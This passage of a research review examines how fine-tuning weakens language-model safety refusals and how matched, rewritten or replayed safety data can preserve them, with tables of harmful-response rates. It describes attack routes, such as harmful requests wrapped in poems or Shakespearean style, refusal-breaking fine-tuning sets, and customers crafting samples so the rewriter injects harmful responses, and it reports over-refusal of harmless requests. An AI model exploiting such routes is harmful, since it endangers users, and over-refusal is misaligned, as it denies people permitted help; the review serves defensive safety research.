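The large improvements all came from altered formats. When Eiras and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on the ordinary formats of all seven tasks, it answered no harmful instructions and at most 18% of harmful questions, even when the fine-tuning data contained no safety examples. Teaching a model to answer exam questions in the usual format may therefore do little damage to its safety. Cao and colleagues also usually found only small changes in refusals after training on mathematics and medical exams.

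On harmful questions in ordinary formats, rewriting actually did worse than leaving the safety data alone.

| Task, ordinary format | Answered after unmodified safety data | Answered after rewritten safety data |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0% | 19% |
| MMLU | 3% | 9% |
| PIQA | 3% | 11% |

The theory predicts the opposite result if the test requests were in the same format as the fine-tuning data. Perhaps the rewriting model made some refusals less clear when it fitted them to a question-and-answer layout, or lost the harmful purpose of some requests. Either error would weaken the safety data, but a measure of format similarity wouldn't detect it. The experiments don't separate these explanations, so for now the result is evidence against a simple rule that closer formats always give safer models.

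Rewriting also gives a hostile customer a new way to attack. The customer supplies the four samples that the rewriting model imitates, and Eiras and colleagues warn that someone could design these samples to make the model replace the refusal with a harmful response. The laboratory would then be adding that response to the training data itself. Checking each rewritten pair against the policy would reduce this risk but add to the cost of rewriting a safety set for every customer.

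The researchers also tried a simpler defence, adding a line to the system prompt that told the model not to be unconditionally obedient. This only reduced the rate on harmful instructions for the hardest PIQA format from 80% to 72%.

### Which inputs did the rewritten data match?

Eiras and colleagues' description of their evaluation implies that they put the harmful test requests into the format of the fine-tuning data. If so, the rewritten refusals matched both the customer's data and the test. The developer then had something close to labelled examples from the target domain, which is the most favourable case in the theory.

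The equivalent test for a mathematics tutor would use harmful requests written as word problems. That test is reasonable if users can send only word problems, for instance because the product places every message inside a fixed template. If users can type anything, many harmful requests will arrive as plain sentences, and success on word problems is weak evidence that the model will handle them safely.

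This overlap also makes it hard to tell why the method works. The rewritten examples may have helped because they resembled the test requests, or because they counteracted what the customer's data was teaching the model about that format. The textbook domain adaptation bounds cover the first explanation but not the second, which depends on how fine-tuning changes an already trained model.

### Matching style with 50 examples

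Format can also mean the kind of text a user asks for. "Write a poem about how to read a flatmate's messages unnoticed" combines a harmful purpose with a harmless style. For *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o strip the style from 2,134 harmful requests from seven test sets, leaving only the purpose. Of 36 models, 32 answered more of the original requests than of the stripped ones.

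The stripped requests are often fragments and may ask for less than the originals, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that style is responsible. Better evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which researchers added six styles to 50 harmful purposes. The average harmful-response rate rose by 1.5 percentage points for lists, 10.2 for poems and 28.7 for Shakespearean English.

Fine-tuning on requests in one style makes a model more likely to answer harmful requests in that style. After training on 1,000 harmless requests for lists, Llama-3.1-8B became especially likely to answer harmful requests for lists, and training on poems did the same for poems. The effect persisted when the test requests asked for a list in different words, but it was much weaker when they shared only the opening word with the training data. The model therefore seems to have learned something about requests for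 lists, not just a reaction to a particular phrase.

Xiao and colleagues proposed a defence called SafeStyle, which adds 50 safety examples written in the style of the fine-tuning data. In the main experiments, the fine-tuning data were 10,000 harmless requests in one style, so the safety examples made up about 0.5% of the total. When a dataset has many styles, GPT-4o first extracts the style phrases. The developer then samples ten two-word phrases according to how often they occur, and GPT-4o adds one or more of them to each safety example.

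The researchers tested three models on six single styles and on two real datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. The table gives the change in the harmful-response rate relative to the original model, in percentage points. The single-style figures are averages over the six styles.

| Model and fine-tuning data | No safety data | 50 unmodified examples | 50 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, single styles | +28.6 | +11.6 | −11.6 |
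| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | +29.5 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Alpaca | +17.8 | +4.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single styles | +34.6 | +3.2 | −10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | +41.6 | −3.7 | −4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | +4.8 | −0.8 | −4.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B, single styles | +16.7 | +4.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Dolly | +33.8 | −5.2 | −5.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B, Alpaca | −0.3 | −4.5 | −5.7 |

Adding safety data made a larger difference than matching it in two of the three models, even for single styles. Fifty unmodified examples lowered Llama's average by 31 points, and matching them lowered it by another 14. For Qwen, matching made the larger difference, lowering the average by 23 points, compared with 17 from adding the unmodified examples. Requests for Shakespearean English lower the averages, because the original Qwen and Llama models answered many harmful requests in that style and SafeStyle taught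 them to refuse. Matching helped in the other styles too. For example, after training on legal documents, Qwen's rate rose by 44.5 points with unmodified examples and fell by 6.4 with matched ones.

For the single styles, the researchers put the test requests into the same style as the fine-tuning data, so the safety data again matched both, which is the favourable case. On Dolly and Alpaca, they left the test requests unchanged, and matched safety data improved on unmodified safety data by 0.6 to 5.8 points. Some of these differences are too small to interpret, given how much safety results varied with the fine-tuning set-up in Fraser and colleagues' study.

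The theory predicts this contrast. The unmodified safety examples already have varied styles and the test requests kept their original wording, so the safety data probably covered most of the target before any matching. A uniform style, such as that of legal documents, leaves a larger gap between the safety data and the target, so rewriting can help more.

An experiment on the choice of style supports the same interpretation. When Llama trained on list requests, unmodified safety examples and examples with the style removed also reduced harmful responses, but when it trained on poems, only poem-style safety examples fully preserved refusals. This is probably because ordinary safety data contains requests similar to list requests but very few poems, though Xiao and colleagues did not measure the overlap.

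The researchers repeated the test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Training on news stories raised its harmful-response rate by 6.3 points without safety data and by 1.7 points with unmodified safety examples. With matched safety examples, the rate fell by 0.7 points. Training without safety data did less damage here than in most of the earlier runs, so this is a weak test of the method. All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest open one has 12 billion parameters.

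One of the rival defences can also preserve refusals without rewriting any data. It limits how much fine-tuning can change the first few tokens of a response. On Llama, it kept the change in every style between −6.5 and +0.6 points. But models trained with it learned less of what the customer wanted. For legal documents, Qwen's win rate against GPT-4o's answers rose by 11.5 points with this defence and by 29.7 with SafeStyle.

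### Why did Paraphrase do less well in the second set of experiments?

Xiao and colleagues also tested Paraphrase, again with 50 safety examples. It did about as well as unmodified safety data. Averaged over the six styles, Llama's harmful-response rate rose by 4.8 points with Paraphrase and 3.2 with unmodified data. Gemma's rose by 3.5 and 4.9 points, respectively. On poems, the style where Llama's rate rose most with unmodified data, it rose by 22.4 points with Paraphrase and 16.6 with unmodified data, and fell by 1.5 with SafeStyle.

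Differences between the two set-ups may explain the apparent failure to replicate. Eiras and colleagues saw their large improvements on data designed to weaken refusals, while Xiao and colleagues used harmless data in unusual styles. The instructions to the rewriting model also differ. SafeStyle adds a specific style to each request, whereas Paraphrase asks the model to infer the style from four samples. If the model imitated the samples' general tone but didn't ask for a poem, the rewritten examples would have missed the feature that mattered.

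If that is what happened, the theory would predict the disappointing result, because the safety data still wouldn't cover the target. Nobody has checked, but a developer could do so before training by measuring the classifier distance between the rewritten requests and the customer's data, using only features of style. A large distance would mean that the rewriting had missed some differences in style.

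### Matching responses to the model's own way of answering

Rewriting can also change the response instead of the request. Developers often take safe responses from a stronger model or human writers, and these may be worded very differently from anything the target model would produce. Training on these responses can damage the model's unrelated abilities, which researchers call a safety tax.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had the target model rewrite the reasoning and the final answer of each safety example in its own words, in two separate steps. A filter restored the original text when a rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of carrying it out. Training then proceeded as usual.

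They applied this to three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each and trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, s1.1-7B. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Safety dataset | Reasoning score, original responses | Reasoning score, rewritten responses | Safe responses, original | Safe responses, rewritten |
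|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered much of the lost reasoning ability in two of the three cases and left safety almost unchanged, though it made responses to jailbreak prompts somewhat less safe. With DirectRefusal, the share of safe responses to one set of jailbreak prompts fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. For a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, it fell from 91.6% to 82.0%, while the reasoning score rose from 47.0% to 60.1%.

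A short calculation helps to explain why a model's own wording does less damage. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y to request x. Training on y changes the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y | x), the gradient of the log probability. Averaged over responses that the model itself would give, this direction is

E<sub>y∼π</sub>[∇ log π(y | x)] = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0.

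Suppose a model refuses a certain request 30% of the time, and a single parameter sets the log-odds of refusing. Each refusal in the training data pushes that parameter up by 0.7, and each answer pushes it down by 0.3. If the training data consists of 100 of the model's own responses, 30 refusals and 70 answers, the upward and downward pushes each total 21 and cancel.

Safety training has to break this balance for the decision to refuse, but not for vocabulary, length or reasoning style. If the model rewrites a refusal in its own words, training on it mostly affects the decision. Training on refusals in another model's words also shifts the model towards that model's writing style, and this change can spread to its answers to mathematics and science questions. The calculation strictly applies only to the first training step and to responses sampled freely from the model, so it gives a reason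 to expect less damage from rewritten refusals but no estimate of how much less.

Domain adaptation theory does little to explain this result, because rewriting the responses changes neither the requests nor the labelling rule. The divergence between safety data and deployment inputs therefore stays the same. A refusal of a plain request, even in the model's own words, gives the model no new evidence about multiple-choice questions or word problems. Response matching reduces the ability a model loses in safety training, but it can't replace request matching where the safety data lacks a format.

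### How strong is the evidence for response matching?

Xie and colleagues support their explanation with an experiment on 600 DirectRefusal examples. As they raised the share of rewritten responses from 0% to 100%, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 29.0% to 66.4%, and the trained model's solutions became more similar to those of the original model. But they measured this similarity on the same problems, and a model that stops solving problems correctly will write different solutions, so the correlation is weaker evidence about the cause than it first appears.

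Another possible explanation is that rewriting helps by making the reasoning longer and more varied, whether or not the words are the model's own. DirectRefusal contains short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, and R1-ACT uses the same three-step structure throughout. Training on such reasoning may teach a model to reason less. STAR-1 has more deliberate reasoning, and rewriting helped it by only 3.4 points, compared with 30.2 and 21.2 for the other two. Comparing the target model's rewrites with equally long and varied rewrites from another model would distinguish the two explanations.

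In a run with small, low-rank updates, the model trained on the original responses had the same scores on three safety tests as the untrained model, so it had apparently learned nothing about refusing. With rewritten responses, it responded safely 98.7% of the time and kept its reasoning score. The gradient argument doesn't predict that the original responses would have no effect at all, so this difference may be due more to the training settings than to matching.

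Work on mathematics without any safety data supports the same conclusion as the main results. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of rewriting worked solutions before fine-tuning. In self-distillation, the model restates the reference solution. The paper's own method trains a separate rewriter to produce correct and varied solutions that are probable under the original model given only the question. The results for Llama-3.2-3B were as follows:

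| Training data | Relative gain in mathematics | Relative loss in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| Self-distillation | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Trained rewriter | 11.8% | 4.5% |

Their reason for training a rewriter also applies to safety data. A model may write differently when it restates a given text than when it answers a question unaided. Asking a model to rewrite a refusal "in its own words" therefore matches only part of how it naturally answers, and a closer match might reduce the safety tax further.

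Both methods take their target from the model as it was before training. On-policy self-distillation instead uses responses from the current version throughout training, so the match stays up to date as the model changes. The model responds to a request unaided, and a copy that also sees a good answer or other extra context corrects the response. Xie and colleagues mention this kind of self-distillation as a possible extension of their method but did not test it.

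### Replaying safety data that the model generates

A customer fine-tuning a laboratory's model usually has no access to the original safety data. With generative replay, the customer can instead have the safety-trained model write harmful requests and refusals before fine-tuning begins, then mix these into the new data. The idea comes from older work on forgetting, where researchers repeat data from earlier training or have the model generate similar data.

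Replay tries to match the original safety data in both requests and responses. In the domain adaptation bound, this should help keep the source error low during fine-tuning, but it doesn't reduce the divergence from the deployment inputs. Replay should therefore prevent the general loss of refusals after training on Dolly or Alpaca better than it prevents failures in a new format. The results for 50 unmodified examples fit this prediction, since they were very effective on Dolly and much less so on legal documents. This support is only indirect, because the examples came from an existing dataset and not from the model itself.

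The quality of the replay depends on the model that produces it. A model that rarely writes exam-style requests when asked for harmful ones will leave them out of the replayed data. A model that already answers some harmful requests will reproduce those mistakes unless someone filters them out. A developer could combine the two approaches by generating refusals from the model and rewriting the requests in the customer's format. This should protect general ability and cover the new format, but that is an inference from separate experiments.

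### What does matching cost in accuracy and over-refusal?

Rewritten safety data usually had little effect on the customer's task. In the ordinary formats, at a mixing rate of 50%, it lowered Llama-2's accuracy by 1.7 points on HellaSwag, 1.9 on MMLU and 0.6 on PIQA compared with training on the customer's data alone. Unmodified safety data had a similar effect on HellaSwag and MMLU. With free-form instructions, PIQA accuracy fell by 11.7 points with rewritten data and by 17.8 with unmodified data, so rewriting did not cause the loss.

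Over-refusal is more of a concern. Eiras and colleagues gave the PIQA models 50 harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How do I shoot a photo?" The original Llama-2 refused 78% of them. Every fine-tuned version refused fewer, but those trained with rewritten data typically refused more than those trained with other safety data. At a mixing rate of 50%, rewritten data gave the highest refusal rate in three of the four formats.

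We would expect this from the two-rule example. In the customer's format, every harmful-sounding request in the training data comes with a refusal, and almost all the other requests sound harmless, so the rules "refuse if harmful" and "refuse if it sounds harmful" fit the data equally well. Rewriting refusals in the customer's format rules out "refuse only if plain" but not "refuse if it sounds harmful". Plain refusals don't rule out "refuse if it sounds harmful" either, but the model may apply what it learns from them less often in the customer's format.

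The natural remedy is to add harmless requests that contain alarming words, in the same format and with helpful answers. Results from Xie and colleagues offer some indirect support. A model trained on all 959 R1-ACT examples, which include harmless requests, avoided over-refusal on 81% of a test set, compared with 44% for a model trained on ten R1-ACT examples, all harmful. The training sets also differ in size, so the harmless examples may not explain the whole gap. Cutting the data from 1,000 examples to ten barely changed the figure for DirectRefusal (50% and 52%) but lowered it from 49% to 30% for STAR-1.

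The SafeStyle experiments measured helpfulness on ordinary requests, and SafeStyle ranked slightly below unmodified safety data on average. Ordinary requests rarely sound harmful, so this measure would miss most over-refusal. A fairer test would put harmless requests that sound alarming into the customer's format and count refusals. For a legal assistant, one such request might be to draft a document explaining the sentence for murder.

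## Why can similarity to the fine-tuning data also weaken safety?

The rewriting experiments suggest that safety data should resemble the fine-tuning data, but Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained models for safety on examples that varied in their similarity to a later task, then fine-tuned the models on that task. The models whose safety data was more similar to the task usually answered harmful requests more often afterwards. The order of training is the most likely explanation for the conflict, though the evidence for it is indirect.

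### Choosing safety data by similarity

Companies rarely publish the safety data behind their chat models, so Hsiung and colleagues did the safety training themselves. They trained the base version of Llama-2 7B, which had only been pretrained, on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safety data. The safety data paired 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails with responses from Llama-2 7B Chat.

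To rank the safety examples, they ran these and the fine-tuning data through a chat model with no safety training and recorded its internal activations at the last token of each response. They scored each safety example by the average cosine similarity between its activations and those of the fine-tuning examples. They then trained separate models on the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring examples and a random selection, in sets of either 1,000 or 5,000.

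The similarity here is weaker than in the rewriting experiments because Hsiung and colleagues selected existing requests without rewriting them. The set most similar to a summarization task probably still consisted of short harmful questions. The activations came from the end of the response, so the wording of a refusal could also affect an example's rank. The top 5,000 and bottom 5,000 of the 7,774 examples overlap heavily, with 2,226 in common.

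The later fine-tuning used one of four datasets: Alpaca, SAMSum (16,000 chat conversations with summaries), 100 harmless examples chosen because they weaken refusals, and 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The table gives the harmful-response rates for Llama-2 7B, in percent.

| Fine-tuning data | All 7,774 | 5,000 similar | 5,000 random | 5,000 dissimilar | 1,000 similar | 1,000 random | 1,000 dissimilar |
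|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3.33 | 7.00 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 21.67 | 21.67 | 21.33 |
| Alpaca | 32.33 | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 | 48.33 | 56.33 | 45.33 |
| SAMSum | 29.67 | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 | 55.00 | 48.67 | 47.67 |
| 100 harmless | 69.67 | 74.33 | 72.67 | 71.67 | 78.33 | 77.00 | 76.67 |
| 100 harmful | 64.00 | 67.00 | 66.67 | 69.67 | 76.67 | 76.33 | 76.33 |

With 5,000 safety examples and fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model trained on similar data answered five percentage points more of the harmful requests than the one trained on dissimilar data. Hsiung and colleagues report a largest difference of 10.33 points, which matches the result for Llama-2 13B on SAMSum (80.33% against 70.00%). However, their appendix shows a 20-point difference for Gemma-2 2B with 1,000 safety examples and SAMSum, where the model answered 88.33% of harmful requests after training on similar data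 and 68.33% after training on dissimilar data.

### Are the differences larger than the noise?

Hsiung and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, possibly because the first stage of training took about ten hours on eight GPUs. The percentages are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, which would make the five-point difference on Alpaca a difference between 134 and 119 harmful responses. If the two sets of responses were independent, the choice of prompts alone would give that difference a standard error of about four points. The standard error is probably a little lower because both models answered the same prompts.

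A single gap of two or three points in the table doesn't mean much, because results also vary with the random seed and can depend on when fine-tuning stops. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times on Dolly with the same settings and different seeds. In the worst case, the harmful-response rate after four epochs ranged from 73% to 82%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell, so the Alpaca and SAMSum comparisons, made after three epochs, might look different after one.

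The direction of the effect is much more consistent than its size. Hsiung and colleagues compared 36 pairs across five models without any added defence. The model trained on similar data was less safe in 35 of them, which would almost never happen by chance. But harm did not rise steadily with similarity, because on Alpaca the model trained on the random set was less safe than the one trained on the similar set in six of nine comparisons.

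Several of the models trained on similar data were already less safe before fine-tuning began, which is a bigger problem for treating these results as evidence about fine-tuning. The next table gives the harmful-response rate for models trained on similar data minus the rate for those trained on dissimilar data, in percentage points. Both columns are averages over the four fine-tuning datasets.

| Model | Safety examples | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
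|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 5,000 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama-2 13B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 5,000 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1,000 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 5,000 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 1,000 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 5,000 | −0.8 | 3.9 |

The gap averaged 3.9 points before fine-tuning and 5.8 after it, so about two thirds of the final gap existed before fine-tuning. Hsiung and colleagues describe the three kinds of safety data as giving equally safe models before fine-tuning. That is true of Llama-2 7B and roughly true of Qwen, but not of the other models.

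The theory in the earlier sections could explain the poorer starting point if the similar sets covered fewer of the harmful requests in the test. Their similarity scores had a narrower range than those of the dissimilar sets, and their content may have been less varied too. But coverage can't be the full explanation, because a random sample should cover the most, and the dissimilar sets nearly always did better than random samples.

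### More safety data or less similar safety data?

The number of safety examples often mattered more than their similarity to the fine-tuning data. When Llama-2 7B had trained on all 7,774 safety examples, it answered 32.33% of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a lower rate than with any of the smaller sets.

This comparison also tests whether similar examples weaken safety. The full set consists of the 5,000 dissimilar examples plus the 2,774 most similar ones, so if similar examples did harm, adding them should have raised the harmful-response rate. On Alpaca and SAMSum, adding them lowered the rate in eight of ten cases across the five models, including a drop of almost 17 points for Llama-2 13B on SAMSum. On the two datasets of 100 examples chosen to break refusals, adding them lowered the rate in only three of ten cases. A developer who expects ordinary customers therefore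 has little reason to delete the refusals that resemble their data. For deliberate attacks, the evidence slightly favors deleting them.

Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a company offering fine-tuning could keep several safety-trained models and fine-tune the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's dataset. They also recommend keeping safety data private, so that attackers can't imitate it. They didn't test that second idea directly, because they fitted the safety data to the fine-tuning task and didn't try building fine-tuning data to imitate existing safety data, as an attacker would.

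Adding safety data to the fine-tuning run had a larger effect than either choice. In one set of runs, safety examples from another collection made up 3% of the fine-tuning data, or roughly 480 examples for SAMSum. The model trained earlier on 5,000 dissimilar examples answered 2.00% of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on SAMSum with these examples, compared with 35.67% without them.

A version of Llama-2 7B with no earlier safety data ended at 17.67% when the SAMSum run included 3% safety data. The model trained earlier on all 7,774 safety examples, with none during fine-tuning, ended at 29.67%. A few hundred safety examples during fine-tuning were more effective than thousands before it, but the two sets came from different collections, so their content may account for some of the difference.

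### How the order of training could explain the conflict

Eiras and colleagues mixed rewritten refusals into a customer's data, so the model trained on refusals and task examples together. In the main experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, the safety data came first, and nothing in the later training rewarded the model for keeping what it had learned. Neural networks often lose earlier abilities under these conditions, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The domain adaptation bounds don't account for this loss because they ignore the order of the training examples.

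A model with two adjustable numbers shows how similarity could help in one case and hurt in the other. Suppose the model gives every prompt a refusal score and refuses if the score is positive. It adds one number to the score if the prompt has the task's format, and the other if the prompt's content is harmful. Both numbers start at zero. Training moves the score to 1 for each safety example and to −1 for each harmless task example.

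If the safety data are plain harmful requests, safety training sets the harm number to 1 and leaves the format number unchanged. If they are harmful requests in the task's format, both features are present, and gradient descent splits the refusal equally between them, setting each number to ½. Fine-tuning on harmless task examples then lowers the format number to −1. This removes the half of the refusal that depended on format and leaves a harm number of only ½.

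When the fine-tuning run includes the same matched examples, the model has to give −1 to harmless prompts in the format and 1 to harmful ones. The only solution is a format number of −1 and a harm number of 2.

| Safety data | When the model sees them | Score of a plain harmful request | Score of a harmful request in the task's format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Before fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |
| Matched | Before fine-tuning | ½ | −½ |
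| Plain | During fine-tuning | 1 | 0 |
| Matched | During fine-tuning | 2 | 1 |

Matched data give the weakest refusals when they come before the task examples and the strongest when they are mixed with them. Order makes no difference for plain data, because plain refusals share no features with the task examples.

This account is an inference, and one result fits it badly. In the two-number model, the original safety data stop mattering once the fine-tuning run includes safety examples and lasts long enough. Yet when Hsiung and colleagues added 3% safety data to Alpaca, the gap between the models with similar and dissimilar original safety data grew from 5 points to 10 (27.67% against 17.33%). Perhaps 3% was too little, or training too short, to replace what the model learned in the first stage. That stage also included 52,000 ordinary conversations, which should have kept the model from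 putting much weight on format.

### Do fine-tuned models forget refusals only in some contexts?

Experiments with prompt templates give separate evidence that fine-tuning weakens safety most on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data. A template is the fixed text that a product places around each user's message. It may include a safety prompt, which instructs the model to be helpful but avoid harm. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 7B Chat on GSM8K with one template, then tested it with the same template or a different one.

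Developers usually use the same prompt template in training and testing, because a mismatch can lower performance. When Lyu and colleagues included the safety prompt in both, the model gave the most harmful grade of response to 18.08% of 400 harmful requests. When they trained without the safety prompt and added it only for testing, the rate fell to 1.08%. These are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of 2.49 and 0.12 points, so the difference is much larger than the variation between seeds. Accuracy on the mathematics problems was 33.5% when training included the safety prompt and 30.0% when it didn't, up from 6.5% for the original model with the safety prompt. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same change lowered the harmful rate from 27.0% to 4.5% with almost no loss of accuracy.

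The two-number model suggests a reason, if we treat the safety prompt as another feature that raises the refusal score. Fine-tuning on thousands of mathematics problems that begin with the safety prompt and end in a helpful answer would weaken the prompt's effect on that score. Without the prompt in the fine-tuning data, the language model would keep its old response to it. Lyu and colleagues say they don't yet understand the mechanism.

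For each of the three chat templates in the main comparison, the model's rate of harmful responses was highest after fine-tuning with that same template. But using a different template at test time doesn't by itself protect the model. After fine-tuning with a minimal template, the rate was 11.0% with that template and 20.5% with a second one that also had no safety prompt.

They also added 2,483 safety examples, mostly single-sentence requests, to the GSM8K run. Harmful responses to similar requests fell almost to zero. They then wrote 100 prompts that open like a school mathematics problem and end with a harmful request. With the minimal template, the original model failed on 4% of these, the fine-tuned model on 22%, and the one with added safety examples on 14%. This matches the third row of the table above, where mixing plain refusals into fine-tuning gives little protection against harmful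 requests in the task's own format. The result comes from a single run, and all 100 prompts build on the same harmful request.

The responses in the fine-tuning data matter as well as the prompts. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones that Llama-3.2-1B had written itself. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers weakened its safety far less than fine-tuning it on the original ones, and with Dolly, safety improved slightly after one epoch. The prompts were the same in both cases, so their similarity to the safety data can't by itself explain how much a model forgets.

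### What happens to the parameters

Hsiung and colleagues propose that similar data activate the same internal pathways, so fine-tuning changes the weights that produce refusals. To test this, they tracked Llama-2 7B while it trained on the 100 harmful examples. After 15 steps, the harmful-response rate was 83.33% for the model with 1,000 similar safety examples and 78.00% for the one with dissimilar examples. But in the main results, after the full 25 steps, the rates were 76.67% and 76.33%. Similar data therefore made the model lose its refusals slightly faster at most. Hsiung and colleagues did not measure which weights changed.

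Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, analyse the weights directly. Let θ* be the parameters after safety training, g the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at that point, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. After a short training time t, the parameters have moved by

Δθ ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g.

The resulting loss of safety is roughly ½ Δθ<sup>T</sup> F Δθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the model's responses to safety prompts change as the parameters move. In the models that Springer and colleagues examined, a few directions accounted for most of F, so the loss depends mainly on how far the parameters move in those directions.

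If g points partly along a sensitive direction, the displacement in that direction grows in proportion to the training time t and the damage to safety in proportion to t², so doubling the training time quadruples the damage. If g avoids the sensitive directions at first, a check at the start of training would find nothing wrong, but the term H g can still bend the path towards them. The displacement then grows as t² and the damage as t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

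Springer and colleagues call this degradation inevitable, but only under conditions that include the bending, which they did not measure because doing so takes too much computation. The proof of the t⁴ law also has a gap. It subtracts an error term that can be as large as t³, which is bigger than t⁴ when t is small. The law is a plausible description of gradual drift, but the paper does not prove it.

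Their experiments concern the simpler case of direct overlap. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, which measures how far the weights moved in sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score separated the datasets that did serious damage from those that did less, with one exception. With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harm. Calculating it also requires the weights of an already fine-tuned model, so developers can't yet use it to predict harm in advance.

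They describe the loss of safety as "task-dependent (not similarity based)", and cite earlier work by Hsiung's group as evidence that natural measures of a task predict the damage poorly. The two papers may disagree less than this suggests, because two datasets can produce similar activations in a model and still move its weights in different directions. The damage also depends on the starting model. After full fine-tuning on the same 100 mathematics problems, the average harm score on a scale of 1 to 5 rose from 1.24 to 3.42 for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 1.11 to 1.38 for Llama-3.2-3B.

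The same geometry gives a reason why mixing in safety data helps. Suppose fine-tuning pushes the model along a sensitive direction with constant force a, and F has size λ in that direction. Without safety data, the displacement keeps growing. With a mixing rate m, the safety examples pull back with a force of mλ times the displacement, and the movement stops at

(1 − m)a / (mλ).

The safety examples in the mix pull on the model's parameters only in directions that affect the loss on those examples. Plain refusals may therefore exert little pull on the parameters that govern behaviour in a new format, whereas refusals matched to that format should pull against the changes that training on the task makes. This prediction extends the analysis by Springer and colleagues beyond the case they studied and assumes that the model stays close to its starting point.

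### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would vary similarity at both stages. Researchers would train some models on similar safety data and others on dissimilar safety data, then fine-tune each with similar, dissimilar or no safety data mixed in. All six conditions would use the same number of examples at each stage. Hsiung and colleagues came close to this design in their runs with added safety data, but they did not vary the similarity of the added examples.

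If order explains the conflict, safety data similar to the fine-tuning data should do worse than dissimilar data in the first stage and better in the second. The second-stage advantage should be largest on harmful requests in the task's format, so the test would need both those and plain requests. If similar refusals also did worse when mixed into fine-tuning, the explanation would be wrong, and rewriting would have to work for some reason other than similarity as Hsiung and colleagues measure it.

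The experiment would need both selected and rewritten requests, because a collection of short questions may contain nothing close to the task's format. It should also compare models that are equally safe before fine-tuning. In the worst case that Fraser and colleagues found, results from five seeds spanned nine points, which suggests a standard deviation of about four. With that much variation, reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about ten runs per condition, whereas Hsiung and colleagues report one.

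## How far can a small matched set go?

A laboratory that rewrites refusals for each customer has to decide how many to write and how much weight to give them relative to its ordinary safety data. Ben-David and colleagues prove a bound for a simpler version of this problem, in which a developer has many labelled examples from the source and a few from the target. The bound gives an exact formula for the best weight, but its numbers mean little for a language model.

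### A bound for mixed training data

Suppose the mathematics tutor's developer has 5,000 ordinary safety examples and also 100 prompts from real users of the tutor, each with the right response. In general, let there be m<sub>S</sub> source examples and m<sub>T</sub> target examples, m in total. Training minimizes

α · (error on the target examples) + (1 − α) · (error on the source examples).

Training uses only the source examples when α is 0 and only the target examples when α is 1. Pooling the data weights every example equally, which makes α equal to m<sub>T</sub>/m, or about 0.02 for the tutor.

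Let ĥ be the model that training selects and h* the model in the class with the lowest target error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R<sub>T</sub>(ĥ) ≤ R<sub>T</sub>(h*) + 4√(α²/m<sub>T</sub> + (1 − α)²/m<sub>S</sub>) · √(2v ln(2m + 2) + 2 ln(8/δ)) + 2(1 − α)A.

Here v is the VC dimension, as before. The total gap between source and target, A, is the sum of half the estimated divergence, the sampling error of that estimate, and the joint error λ.

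The middle term is sampling error. Its first square root is one over the square root of the effective sample size, so it is smallest when all examples count equally. For the tutor, pooling gives an effective sample size of 5,100. At α = 0.5, the effective sample size drops to 392 because 100 examples then carry half the weight.

The last term is bias, which arises because the source examples pull the model towards whatever works best on the source. Only giving the target examples more weight reduces it, not adding more source examples, and that shift in weight increases the sampling error.

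### The best weight

Ben-David and colleagues find the best compromise after dropping the constants and logarithms, which leaves

√v · √(α²/m<sub>T</sub> + (1 − α)²/m<sub>S</sub>) + (1 − α)A.

Write K for v/A². If m<sub>T</sub> is at least K, the best weight α* is 1. Otherwise it is

α* = (m<sub>T</sub>/m) · (1 + m<sub>S</sub>/√(Km − m<sub>S</sub>m<sub>T</sub>)).

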